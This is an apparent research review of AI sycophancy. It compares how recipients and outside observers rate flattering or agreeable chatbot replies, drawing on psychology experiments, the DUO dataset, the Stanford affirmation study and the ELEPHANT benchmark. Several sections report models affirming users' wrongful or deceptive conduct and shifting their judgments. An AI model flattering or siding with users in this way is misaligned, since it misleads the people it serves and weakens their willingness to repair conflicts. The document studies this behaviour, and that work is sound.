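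A chatbot user who rates a reply at leisure can reread it first, and no salesperson is waiting for her answer. If the gap comes from being busy, it should shrink in this setting. If it comes from wanting to believe the praise, extra time won't help much, and she may even spend it finding reasons to agree. The table lists changes to a study that could help distinguish the two explanations.

| Change to the study | If recipients are too busy | If recipients want to believe the praise |
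|---|---|---|
| Recipients reread the reply and rate it with no time limit | Gap shrinks | Gap remains |
| Researchers remind recipients that companies profit from pleasing users | Gap shrinks | Gap changes little |
| Recipients write about one of their own strengths before the chat | Gap changes little | Gap shrinks |
| The chatbot praises a stranger's work instead of the recipient's | Gap changes little | Gap shrinks |

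Experiments by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, described by their university, HKUST in Hong Kong, bear on two of these changes. Participants read a department store's leaflet that praised their fashion sense. Because it was an advertisement, they had good reason to discount the compliment. Those who had five seconds to answer each question rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably than those with unlimited time. This fits the idea that people need time to correct their first reaction to praise.

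The correction did not seem to last. In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet had no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54% picked the flattering store, compared with 80% of those who came back three days later to choose. Chan and Sengupta suggest that the favourable first reaction survives alongside the more sceptical judgement and has more influence once that judgement is no longer fresh in people's minds.

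A third experiment supports Vonk's explanation. Some participants first did an exercise to make them feel good about themselves, such as writing about one of their positive traits. Their quick ratings of the store were lower than those of participants who had not done the exercise. The flattery no longer seemed to affect them, apparently because they already felt good about themselves and had less need for a compliment.

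Both explanations therefore seem partly right. People enjoy praise at once and need time or effort to discount it. A user who clicks thumbs-up immediately is much like the participants who had five seconds to answer, while a considered rating is likely to be closer to an observer's. But the considered rating may understate the later effect of the flattery. A second rating a week later could go up instead of falling towards the observers' average. This is only a possibility, because the coupon experiment measured choices, not ratings.

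People can also recognize flattery and still respond to it. In *Sincere praise and flattery*, participants received sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback from an animated face. They correctly rated the flattery as more flattering and less reliable than the sincere praise, but still preferred the flattering face to the neutral one. So a recipient who tells researchers that a reply was flattery may still have rated it higher because of the flattery.

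Other studies found that recipients can be too suspicious. Main's *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* describes a scenario study in which customers reacted badly to flattery before a purchase, when the salesperson had a clear reason to flatter them. Customers flattered after the purchase also reacted more negatively than the situation warranted. Florida State University (2007) describes related research at a sunglasses kiosk, where sales clerks flattered some of the 102 customers before they bought, flattered others afterwards, and only chatted with the rest.

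Main's finding doesn't necessarily contradict Campbell and Kirmani's. Main compared customers' suspicion with what the situation justified, while Campbell and Kirmani compared customers with observers. Customers could be too suspicious after a purchase, and observers could be even more suspicious.

Clumsy ingratiation can put recipients off. In an experiment in *Evaluation of a person who uses another's name*, men and women talked in pairs for 15 minutes to get to know each other. The researchers had told some of the men to use their partner's name, which they did about six times on average. The women rated these men as phonier, more distant and less desirable as future discussion partners than men who didn't use their names. A chatbot that overdoes its praise could also put the recipient off, and her rating could then be no higher than an observer's even though the chatbot was flattering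 her.

### When flattery also works on the observer

Observers sometimes respond to flattery as recipients do. Cavazza and Guidetti's *Captatio Benevolentiae* tested this with political speeches. In the second experiment, Italian university students read part of a speech by a fictitious candidate for national office. Each student was randomly assigned a version addressed to either university students or farmers, with or without a passage praising the audience's creativity and intelligence. Students who read a speech to students served as recipients, and those who read a speech to farmers served as observers.

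The two groups' ratings are directly comparable because both groups read the same words and answered the same questions. The averages are on a 7-point scale that combines the students' impression of the candidate with their willingness to vote for him.

| Audience of the speech | With flattery | Without flattery | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students (readers are recipients) | 4.52 | 4.27 | 0.25 |
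| Farmers (readers are observers) | 4.34 | 4.02 | 0.32 |

Flattery raised ratings by about the same amount in both groups. The gap between recipients' and observers' ratings was 0.18 with flattery and 0.25 without it, so the relative gap was −0.07, or practically zero. Observers were no more suspicious than recipients, and flattery didn't make either group more suspicious.

Cavazza and Guidetti think that recipients returned the candidate's goodwill, while observers took his praise of farmers as a sign that he was a nice person. If observers react to a complimentary chatbot in the same way, *a* is close to 1 and the gap won't reveal the flattery.

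The experiment was too small to rule out a substantial gap. Cavazza and Guidetti had 134 usable participants across four conditions, after excluding 41 who misremembered the audience. The spread of the ratings implies a standard error of about 0.3 for the relative gap, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.5. The results looked different in their first experiment, which had 63 students. A candidate for student representative was rated 5.31 when he praised the participants' own department, 4.98 when he praised philosophy students and 4.61 when he praised nobody. Only the difference between 5.31 and 4.61 was statistically significant.

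In the second experiment, the gap of 0.25 without flattery could come from simply being addressed, or the students may have approved of a politician who pays attention to young people. Cavazza and Guidetti couldn't tell which, because no farmers took part.

### Envy and other reactions in observers

Observers can also dislike a flatterer for reasons largely unrelated to whether the praise is deserved. In *Attraction and evaluation as a function of the ingratiating style*, 48 engineering students rated either a person who complimented someone else or a person who didn't ingratiate. They found the ingratiating person less attractive and evaluated him less positively. They may have been right to distrust him, but their low ratings would widen any gap between observers' and recipients' ratings.

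Envy is one possible cause. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta (2013) studied observers who saw someone else receive a compliment that appeared sincere. Earlier research suggested that such observers wouldn't think badly of the flatterer. Chan and Sengupta found that the observers' considered opinions could be positive, but their immediate reactions were negative, because seeing someone else praised made them compare themselves with that person, which was unpleasant.

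In these experiments, participants watched a salesperson praise another customer's dress sense. HKUST (2016) reports that observers reacted more negatively when the other customer was similar to them, as one would expect if envy were the cause. They reacted negatively when they had very little time to answer, but not when they could think about it. Observers also came to dislike the praised customer.

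Asking observers to rate slowly should therefore reduce the effect of envy. Paid workers hurrying through a pile of transcripts are a greater concern. They would have less time to suspect a motive, which would make them kinder to the flatterer on Campbell and Kirmani's account, but also less time to get over their envy, which would make them harsher on Chan and Sengupta's. A study that gave some observers a time limit could show which effect is stronger.

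Observers' ratings may not show how flattery has affected the observers themselves. In the last of Chan and Sengupta's experiments, people who had observed flattery disliked the salesperson but were more willing to buy what the salesperson wanted them to buy, a stylish, expensive pair of jeans instead of a plainer, cheaper pair. This was especially true after a delay. Buying the jeans made them feel more stylish and so less envious. An observer who gives a flattering chatbot a low rating could still be influenced by it.

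Observers may also think less of the person who accepts the flattery. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 4,612 participants in total, on how people see leaders who do favours for flatterers. Observers often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery. They then considered the leader less competent, felt less committed to the leader and thought the organization less fair. The effect on perceived warmth was mixed, because leaders whom observers didn't know well could seem warmer for granting a favour.

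Rogers and colleagues suggest that observers expect a savvy leader to be as sceptical as they are, so when the leader rewards the flatterer, naivety seems to them the obvious explanation. But the leader may have seen through the flattery and granted the favour for other reasons, and observers have no way of knowing this.

Something similar might happen when observers read a chatbot transcript. If the user responds "Thank you, I'll resign tomorrow", an observer may think her gullible, decide that the chatbot took advantage of her, and rate its reply lower than if the transcript had ended before her response. Rogers and colleagues measured opinions of the person who was flattered, not of the flattery, so the effect may not carry over to ratings of the reply. Researchers can avoid the problem in short exchanges by ending the transcript after the chatbot's reply, but in longer conversations observers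 have to read the user's reactions.

Researchers should therefore report each group's preference for agreeable over plain replies as well as the relative gap. A relative gap of 1 point could mean that recipients prefer agreeable replies by 1 point and observers are indifferent. It could also mean that flattery hasn't raised recipients' ratings at all and observers mark agreeable replies down by 1 point. In that case, the observers could be envious or perceptive, depending on whether the praise was deserved.

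### What carries over to chatbots

People seem to respond to flattery even when it comes from a machine. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* summarizes several earlier experiments. In one, people who received flattering text from a computer liked it more, and performed better, than people who received no feedback or criticism. In another, flattery improved people's overall impression of the computer and their ratings of its performance. In a third, people responded to a computer's flattery much as they do to a person's, but only if they had a lot of experience with computers. These results concern recipients, so they don't show how observers would rate the same output.

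Like a chatbot, the store that sent Chan and Sengupta's leaflet had never met the people it flattered. The flattery still worked, even though every customer received the same compliment. A chatbot can refer to the user's own work, which probably makes its praise more convincing.

The flatterer's motive is harder to carry over to chatbots. When an employee praises her boss, observers can guess that she wants a promotion. A chatbot has no such motive, although the company that runs it may profit if users enjoy talking to it. Campbell and Kirmani's results suggest that a less obvious motive should produce a larger gap between observers' and recipients' ratings, because observers look for the motive and busy recipients don't. But if observers regard the chatbot as a neutral tool with no motive, they may be no more suspicious than the user, and the gap could disappear.

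Experimenters could tell half of the recipients and half of the observers that the company earns more when users come back. If only the recipients' ratings fall, they had probably overlooked a motive that the observers had already considered. If both groups' ratings fall, neither had thought of it. Even an obvious motive may not be enough to make observers discount flattery. Everyone knows that candidates want votes, yet observers of the political speeches still rated the flattering candidate higher.

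Observers may feel less envy when a chatbot gives the praise, because anyone can open a chatbot and receive praise for their own work, whereas a salesperson's compliment singles out one customer. But some study designs would make envy more likely. If everyone writes an essay on the same topic and then reads the feedback on someone else's, an unfavourable comparison is easiest to make, because the observers are similar to the recipients and have just done the same task. Observers who haven't written an essay would have less reason to compare themselves with the recipient, but would also know less about the task.

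The experiments on flattery also mostly involve a single compliment or a short meeting, while people may talk to the same chatbot every day for months. Users might tire of constant praise and discount it, or come to depend on it. Observers who read one transcript would see neither change. Much AI sycophancy consists of agreeing with the user without complimenting them. Psychologists count opinion conformity as a form of ingratiation, but agreement is harder for an observer to recognize, especially one who holds the same opinion.

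## The same chatbot conversations rated by users and by outsiders

In the flattery experiments, researchers decided who received praise and what it contained. Numaya and colleagues published a dataset, DUO, that gives some idea of how much users and outsiders disagree about chatbot conversations when nobody has designed the chatbot to flatter. That disagreement is a useful baseline when looking for a similar effect in such conversations.

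Thirty-nine online workers held the study's 314 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. Half the conversations were emotional. In these, the worker picked an emotion and described a matching experience, and the model replied as an empathetic listener. The other half were informational. The worker asked about an assigned topic, such as the piano, and the model drew on Wikipedia to answer. Some versions of each model were instructed to match the worker's speaking style, some to differ from it, and some had neither instruction. None were instructed to praise or agree, but in the emotional conversations the model was instructed to acknowledge the user's feelings as much as possible, so those replies probably contain some validation.

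Users rated how much they liked the conversation ("preference"), whether the chatbot was consistent, and how similar its speaking style was to their own. They also rated empathy in the emotional conversations and engagingness in the informational ones. In the table, the "users and outsiders" columns give the correlation between the user's rating and the average of the three outsiders' ratings. The "outsiders only" columns give Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how much the outsiders agreed with one another.

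| Question | Emotional: users and outsiders | Emotional: outsiders only | Informational: users and outsiders | Informational: outsiders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Consistency | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Stylistic similarity | −0.28 | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Empathy | 0.27 | −0.09 | – | – |
| Engagingness | – | – | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Only one of the correlations between users and outsiders, the 0.35, is statistically significant. With about 50 conversations in each group, chance could easily explain the difference between 0.14 and 0.35, so the difference is not good evidence that outsiders judge informational conversations better than emotional ones.

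Some of the disagreement is noise in the outsiders' ratings. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one outsider, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.27 for preference in the informational conversations. Even perfectly consistent user ratings would then be expected to correlate only about 0.52 with that average, and the observed correlation of 0.35 is two thirds of that limit. In the emotional conversations the limit is higher, about 0.65, and the observed correlation is much further below it.

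Noise is a bigger problem for the ratings of stylistic similarity. Numaya and colleagues conclude that users and outsiders perceive different aspects of style. But in the emotional conversations, the outsiders agreed with one another slightly less than chance would predict, so they don't seem to have shared a perception of style that could differ from the user's.

In the informational conversations, users' preference correlated 0.47 with outsiders' ratings of consistency and 0.35 with outsiders' own preference ratings, which they gave while imagining themselves as the user. The difference could be due to chance, but asking outsiders to imagine being the user had no obvious advantage over asking them to report what they could see, which is useful to know when designing studies.

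### Why subtracting the published averages gives the wrong gap

Users' preference ratings averaged 3.96 across all 157 informational conversations, while outsiders' averaged 3.56 across only 46 of them, so the 0.40 gap does not compare ratings of the same set of conversations. Numaya and colleagues did not choose the 46 purely at random. They wanted to cover the whole range of stylistic similarity, so they aimed for ten conversations at each of the users' similarity scores from 1 to 5. They ended up with 46 instead of 50, presumably because too few users had given the lowest score.

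Users rated stylistic similarity 3.86 on average across all 157 conversations. The outsiders read a set chosen to spread evenly across the scores, which would average 3.0, or nearly 3.2 if the four missing conversations all had a score of 1. The users in that set had therefore found the chatbot less like themselves than users did overall.

Those users also tended to like the conversation less. Similarity and preference correlated at 0.67, with standard deviations of 1.06 and 1.11, so each point of similarity goes with about 0.67 × 1.11 / 1.06 = 0.70 points of preference. Since similarity was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower in the subset, the users' average preference there should be about 3.4 to 3.5, slightly below the outsiders' 3.56, so the apparent gap disappears or reverses.

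The subset is unrepresentative, though, because its conversations were chosen by users' ratings. This lowers the users' average a lot but the outsiders' average only a little, since the two groups barely agree. To see how the chatbots did in ordinary use, we need the outsiders' average for all 157 conversations. Outsiders' preference correlated 0.28 with users' similarity scores, and the same method gives an estimate of about 3.7 for that average.

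| Informational conversations | Users' preference | Outsiders' preference | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published averages (157 for users, 46 for outsiders) | 3.96 | 3.56 | 0.40 |
| The 46 conversations both groups rated | about 3.4 to 3.5 | 3.56 | about −0.2 to −0.1 |
| All 157 conversations | 3.96 | about 3.7 | about 0.3 |

The last two rows are rough linear estimates from the published statistics, and Numaya and colleagues did not calculate them. The 0.3 has a standard error of at least 0.14, and probably more because only 34 people produced the 157 conversations, so the true figure could be close to zero. The dataset is public, so anyone could calculate exact figures by weighting the gap for each of the 46 conversations by how common its similarity score was among the 157.

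In the emotional conversations, users averaged 3.47 and outsiders 3.50. After the same adjustments, the gap is about −0.3 for the 50 conversations that outsiders rated and about zero for all 157. If validation had inflated users' ratings, we would expect the larger gap in these conversations, where the chatbot was acknowledging people's feelings. Its absence is only weak evidence against such an effect, because the outsiders were trying to answer as the user would.

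### What users and outsiders paid attention to

In one published example, a user described getting ready to do their taxes. The chatbot guessed wrongly twice, first that something unexpected had come up and then that the user was "cutting it close". The user rated its style 2 for similarity, while the outsiders gave it 4, 4 and 5. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user began formally and drifted towards the chatbot's casual tone. The user would remember having to adapt, whereas the outsiders saw two speakers who ended up sounding alike. This is plausible, but the user may also have given a low rating out of annoyance, having just corrected the chatbot twice.

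In the second example, the user's husband had thrown a surprise party for the user's 50th birthday. The chatbot said "That's awesome!" and added that he must really know how to make the user feel special. The user rated the similarity of style 5, while the outsiders rated it 2, 2 and 4, which puts their average 2.33 points lower. Flattery would produce the same pattern, because it would please the user and leave outsiders unmoved. But the chatbot hardly praised the user, and enthusiasm about a birthday party is reasonable. Although the question was about style, the chatbot's warmth may well have affected the user's rating.

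Users' answers to the different questions were closely related. Their preference correlated with their own ratings of stylistic similarity (0.75) in the emotional conversations, empathy (0.74), and engagingness (0.80) in the informational ones. Outsiders' ratings of style correlated only weakly with users' preference (−0.19 and 0.19). A follow-up by Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), *Dialogue Evaluation Is Affected by How Raters Perceive Stylistic Similarity*, found the same contrast in an English and Japanese dataset.

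People may like chatbots that seem to talk the way they do, or people who enjoyed a conversation may rate it generously on every question. The emotional conversations with GPT-4o favour the second explanation. Users rated the similarity of style 3.59 on average when the model had instructions to match their style and 3.60 when it had instructions to differ. Either the model didn't follow the instructions or the users were mostly rating something else.

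### Outsiders also rate a general impression

The outsiders who rated film recommendations for Müller and colleagues had the same tendency. In their 1,053 sets of ratings of 200 conversations, satisfaction, trust, and the intentions to use and to buy rose and fell together very closely. Accuracy, usefulness, ease of use and three other qualities formed another tight group, which was strongly related to the first. Only five of the 18 qualities were clearly distinct: humanness, rapport, novelty, the quality of explanations, and whether the amount of interaction was adequate.

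Humanness and rapport were also among the least reliable ratings, and averaging the ratings of about five outsiders raised the reliability of humanness only to 0.41. Observers' ratings of trust will therefore largely reflect their overall opinion of the conversation, while their ratings of rapport will be more distinct but very noisy.

Even when asked a narrow question, observers who dislike a reply overall may say that its praise was undeserved without having thought much about the praise. Researchers could check for this by including a question that flattery shouldn't affect, such as whether the reply was easy to read. If the rating gap between users and observers is as large on that question as on the one about praise, the two groups probably differ in their general impression of the reply.

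### Would better observers agree more with users?

Outsiders with relevant training agreed with users somewhat more closely in another study where both groups rated the same conversations. In *Substance over Style*, Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 31 people each talk to five versions of an AI health coach about sleep, fitness and everyday habits. Participants chose scenarios that matched their own interests and answered 19 questions after each conversation. Three professional coaches and an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then answered the same questions about all 155 transcripts. The table shows agreement as intraclass correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and the researchers count anything above 0.4 as fair.

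| Type of question | Users and professional coaches | Users and LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Usability of the chatbot | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Bond between user and coach | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Goal setting | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Motivational interviewing (helping users find their own reasons to change) | 0.25 | 0.26 |

These figures aren't on the same scale as DUO's, and they don't show whether users or coaches gave higher ratings. Still, agreement of about 0.5 is much better than anything in DUO. Expertise may explain the difference, but the studies also differ in other ways. The same three coaches read every transcript, so differences in strictness between raters couldn't make one conversation look better than another. The five AI coaches were also designed to differ, and some failed in ways a reader could see. Users cut short 58% and 71% of their conversations with the two versions that mostly asked questions,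 compared with 16% to 26% for the other three.

The professional coaches weren't entirely neutral either, since they were among the 11 experts whose interviews had shaped the design of the AI coaches, and they may have favoured the versions that followed their advice. Even so, they agreed least with users about motivational interviewing. Users know much better than readers whether a conversation helped them find a reason to change. If flattery mainly affects how users feel about themselves and their plans, it will affect the kind of rating on which even experts find it hard to match users.

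The LLM judge did reasonably well on goal setting but poorly on the bond between user and coach. That makes it a weak replacement for human observers in a study of flattery, where the bond matters more than whether the user left with a measurable goal.

### Users' ratings are noisy too

When users and outsiders disagree, the user's rating may be the wrong one. In a small pilot by Lubrano and colleagues, three people read seven chatbot conversations from the study and predicted the original participants' answers. They correctly identified which of two replies the participant preferred 50%, 63% and 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They also disagreed with one another about these choices, and one pair agreed no more often than chance.

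One of the three readers happened to have been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Asked again weeks later, this person matched only 60% of their own earlier choices between replies, slightly less than the 64% they matched for other people. They also changed their answer about how well the chatbot's replies had suited them. This is one person and one conversation, so the percentages mean little. But outsiders can't be expected to reproduce users' ratings if the users can't do so themselves.

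The readers did worst at working out what participants had wanted from the conversation, such as advice, a chance to vent or company. Their answers overlapped with the participants' own by only 7% to 19% on average, though Lubrano and colleagues note that the readers may have ticked too few options. If readers did misjudge what participants wanted, that is a serious problem for detecting flattery. A warm, uncritical reply may be right for someone who came to vent but wrong for someone who wanted an honest opinion, so an observer has to know what the user wanted to judge whether the warmth was warranted.

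### How large a gap is normal

DUO also gives a rough idea of how much the gap varies between conversations. Based on the published standard deviations and correlations, a conversation's gap typically differs from the average by about 1.4 points in the emotional setting and 1.1 in the informational one, on a 1-to-5 scale. Quite a few conversations would therefore have gaps of 2 points, in both directions, although nobody had told the chatbots to flatter. In one published example, a user who was excited about moving out west gave the conversation a preference rating of 1, while the outsiders averaged 3.67.

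Averaging over many conversations removes most of this variation but not the baseline gap, so the relative gap subtracts the gap for plain replies. In DUO the baseline seems to depend on the type of conversation, with a best estimate of about 0.3 for informational conversations and close to zero for emotional ones. Researchers therefore need to measure their own baseline, with the same questions and the same kind of conversation, instead of using one from another study.

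## Users' approval of agreeable AI set against outside standards

The chatbots in DUO had no instructions to agree with anyone. Other researchers have varied how agreeable an AI is and asked its users what they thought of it. They usually compared users' approval with a measure such as strangers' opinions of what the user had done, or the quality of an email the user later wrote, rather than with observers' ratings of the same replies.

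### How often models side with the user

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in *Science* in March 2026. Before running experiments on people, the Stanford researchers measured how often 11 models affirmed what users had done. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful actions such as deception, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the vote had gone against the poster.

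| Prompts | Humans affirmed the user | Models affirmed the user, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors lost the vote | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful actions | no human comparison | 47% |

The paper's best-known figure, that models affirm users "49% more often" than humans, is almost certainly a difference in percentage points. It is an average over the advice requests and the Reddit posts, and the human rate for the Reddit posts was 0%, so a percentage increase would be meaningless. For the advice requests, the models' average was 48 points above the human rate of 39%, which gives the 87% in the table, more than twice the human rate.

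The percentages cover only replies that clearly affirmed or rejected the user's action. In the preprint, the median model did so in 885 of its 3,027 replies to advice requests and 1,432 of its 6,560 replies about harmful actions. So a model that affirmed 87% of users by this measure may have explicitly affirmed them in only about a quarter of its replies. The researchers found similar results when they also counted implicit approval, such as helping with a plan without questioning it.

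Models also differed widely in how often they affirmed the Reddit authors who had lost the vote. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, Gemini affirmed 18% of them, DeepSeek 76%, and Qwen 79%.

The affirmation can be easy to miss. In an example from Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called the deception "unconventional" and never said it was right, but attributed it to a wish to understand the relationship "beyond material or financial contribution".

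### What the strangers judged

These comparisons are indirect because the Reddit voters judged the user's conduct without seeing the AI's reply. For the advice requests, the figure for humans came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists' answers. The people who wrote these gave their own advice and did not rate anyone else's.

A stranger who blames the user could still think well of a reply that affirms her, perhaps because it calms her down and suggests a sensible next step. Another stranger might side with the user but find the reply fawning. A model's disagreement with the crowd about who is at fault therefore doesn't show how the crowd would have rated its reply.

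The Reddit verdicts do have one advantage over most observers' ratings, because the voters and the models had the same information, which was the author's own post. That account probably favoured the author, but the voters still blamed the author.

The 0% is less informative because it describes a collective verdict. If voters ruled against a post's author by 70 to 30, a model that sided with the author would still agree with 30% of them. It would be fairer to compare the models' 51% with how often a randomly chosen voter sided with the author. That rate would probably be well above zero, though it could still be lower than 51%.

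ELEPHANT, the benchmark on which Gemini was least sycophantic, also uses crowd verdicts this way. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) based it on "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. They define a model as socially sycophantic when it protects the user's face too much, which it can do by praising and comforting the user or by avoiding correction and direct advice.

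In their 2025 version, Cheng and colleagues tested eight models. On open-ended requests for advice, the models offered comfort without criticism in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for humans. They used indirect language in 87% of replies, compared with 20% for humans, and accepted the user's assumptions in 90%, compared with 60%. On Reddit posts where the crowd had blamed the poster, the models cleared the poster in 42% of cases on average.

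Cheng and colleagues treat the crowd's verdict on the Reddit posts as the correct answer, and use human replies to the open-ended requests only for comparison. This distinction is sensible, since a typical human reply to "How can I be more positive?" isn't necessarily a good one. But the verdicts are also opinions, from people who happen to use one forum, and they use the top comment to represent the whole crowd.

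In ELEPHANT, GPT-4o did most of the labelling of the AI's replies, and three outside readers familiar with the project checked 150 examples of each behaviour. After a pilot round where they discussed disagreements, these annotators agreed fairly well (Fleiss' kappa, which is read like Krippendorff's alpha, was at least 0.63). The outsiders in DUO agreed far less about whether they liked a conversation. Readers with some training can apparently agree on whether a reply comforts the user without criticism, even if untrained readers can't agree on how good a conversation is. However, the ELEPHANT annotators labelled behaviour, and no recipient rated the same replies.

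### Whether strangers are the right comparison

*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University published in *Science* in July 2026, responds to the Stanford study. Meng accepts that the experiments show a causal effect on people's behaviour but questions the human baselines. Meng argues that popular online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where "humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

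The Stanford researchers answered in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*. They agree that the right baseline depends on the social role people expect AI to play. Someone who wants an editor expects more criticism than someone who wants an assistant. Many users want several of these roles from the same system, so no single baseline fits. The researchers defend uninvolved strangers' judgments as a standard that matters to society, because people often see AI as a neutral source of information and it is worth knowing whether it sides with the user disproportionately. They add that paid online workers' judgments led to the same conclusions, which makes it less likely that the results come from a peculiarity of Reddit.

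The defence works well for users who ask who was in the wrong, because they want an outside opinion, but less well for users who want to vent. The Reddit posts clearly ask for an outside opinion, while the general requests for advice probably come from both kinds of user, so the 51% is better evidence of sycophancy than the 87%.

A friend used as the standard would know more about the conflict than a stranger and might have good reason to take the user's side, but would also have a relationship to protect. The researchers note that closer relationships carry their own norms and lasting consequences, and they leave open whether friends' answers would be closer to the models' or further away. A study of rating gaps that recruited users' friends as observers would have the same problem, because higher ratings from friends could come from better information or from loyalty. Including an informed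 observer with no connection to the user would help distinguish the two.

### What agreeable replies did to people

The preprint reports two experiments. In the vignette experiment, 804 people each read about a conflict from the Reddit forum in which the crowd had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They then read one AI reply, which either affirmed the poster or agreed with the crowd, and answered questions as if they were the poster. In the live experiment, 800 people recalled a fairly minor conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. In about half the conversations, the AI had been modified to be sycophantic and endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

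The table shows how many points higher or lower people's answers on a 7-point scale were with the sycophantic AI than with the non-sycophantic one. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Question | Vignettes | Own conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Was I in the right? | 2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | 1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Am I willing to repair the relationship? | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
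| How good were the AI's replies? | 0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |

The *Science* version adds another vignette experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. The Decoder reports that across all three experiments, sycophantic replies made people 25% to 62% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. Among participants who wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those with the non-sycophantic AI apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the sycophantic one. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use that AI again.

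One likely reason for the effect on repair is that the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person and their point of view significantly less often, as the researchers found in an exploratory analysis. Users may not notice this omission, and observers may not either unless asked to look for it.

Warmth doesn't seem to explain the results. The researchers gave some vignette replies a friendly, human-sounding style and others a machine-like one, but the style made no significant difference to whether people felt in the right or wanted to repair the relationship. In the added experiment, they told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

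The higher quality ratings are harder to interpret because the non-sycophantic AI in the vignettes sided with the people who had blamed the author. Some of the 0.64-point difference could therefore come from annoyance at criticism rather than pleasure at support. The researchers acknowledge that they had no truly neutral condition, partly because people often take a neutral reply as approval.

In the live experiment, nobody outside the conversation judged who was in the wrong. The researchers asked participants for conflicts similar to four deliberately ambiguous examples, but each participant's conflict was different. Some participants may have been in the right, and for them the sycophantic AI may have given the fairer answer. The results therefore show that agreement changed people's minds, but not how often it changed them for the worse.

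### Readers who imagined being the user

The people in the vignette experiment answered as if they were the person the AI had written to, but the conflict wasn't their own, so they were neither ordinary recipients nor ordinary observers. They most resemble Numaya and colleagues' outsiders, who also judged conversations as if they were the user.

Participants discussing their own conflicts preferred the sycophantic AI by 0.46 points, compared with 0.64 for participants who read vignettes. The difference of −0.18 has a standard error of about 0.20, so there is no sign that having a real stake made sycophantic replies more appealing. If people had to receive flattery themselves for it to work, the preference should have been stronger among participants discussing their own conflicts.

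The two groups saw different replies to different conflicts, and one group had a whole conversation while the other read a single reply, so the difference between them isn't a relative gap. The instruction to answer as the author probably also raised the readers' ratings of the sycophantic reply. Still, readers who had never met the author's friends or family became much more convinced that the author was in the right after reading one supportive reply. The effect was about twice as large as for people discussing their own conflicts, perhaps because the readers had no memories of the events to weigh against the AI's opinion.

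If ordinary observers react similarly, they might rate a sycophantic reply highly because it persuaded them too. *a* in the model of the rating gap could then be well above zero in this setting.

### Why both kinds of AI seemed equally objective

Participants rated both kinds of AI as equally objective, but each had used only one and so couldn't compare them. People who saw both replies side by side might well have noticed the difference.

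In the added vignette experiment, people who considered the AI more objective were more affected by its sycophancy. This supports the researchers' choice of neutral strangers as a standard, since sycophancy does more harm when people regard the AI as a neutral judge. But the researchers didn't assign people to see the AI as objective, so some may have called it objective because it had already convinced them.

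### When more agreement doesn't earn higher ratings

Naveed and Fain tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed in how agreeable they were. People's ratings didn't rise with each increase in agreeableness, which suggests that people don't simply reward agreement.

The versions differed as intended. All four scored between 53% and 54% on a general knowledge test in which the user expressed no opinion, so differences in knowledge don't explain their different accuracy under pressure. Naveed and Fain also gave each version 1,591 pairs of Reddit posts describing the same conflict from opposite sides, and counted how often it cleared both people. This test doesn't require a crowd verdict, but clearing both people isn't always a mistake, because in some conflicts neither is to blame.

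| Version | Correct after pressure | Cleared both sides of a conflict | Discussions after which the user was less confident | Improvement in the user's email (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | 13.9% | 0.337 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 24.6% | 3.6% | 0.285 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0.316 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | 9.7% | 0.239 |

The ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust come from 200 people who each talked to one version about a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics, and stronger moderation of social media. On 5-point scales, the objective version scored 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than each of the others for respect and about 0.5 to 0.6 points lower for satisfaction. For trust, it scored about 0.5 points lower than the baseline.

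Users disliked the least agreeable version, but they rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the baseline. The baseline had the highest average satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), though chance could explain its lead.

One reason may be that the baseline was already about as flattering as users wanted. In another test, the user said they really liked a piece of work before asking for feedback. This made the baseline's feedback more positive in 94.7% of the comparisons that weren't ties, the strongly sycophantic version's in 90.4%, and the objective version's in 65.2%. An average of 4.41 out of 5 also leaves little room for improvement.

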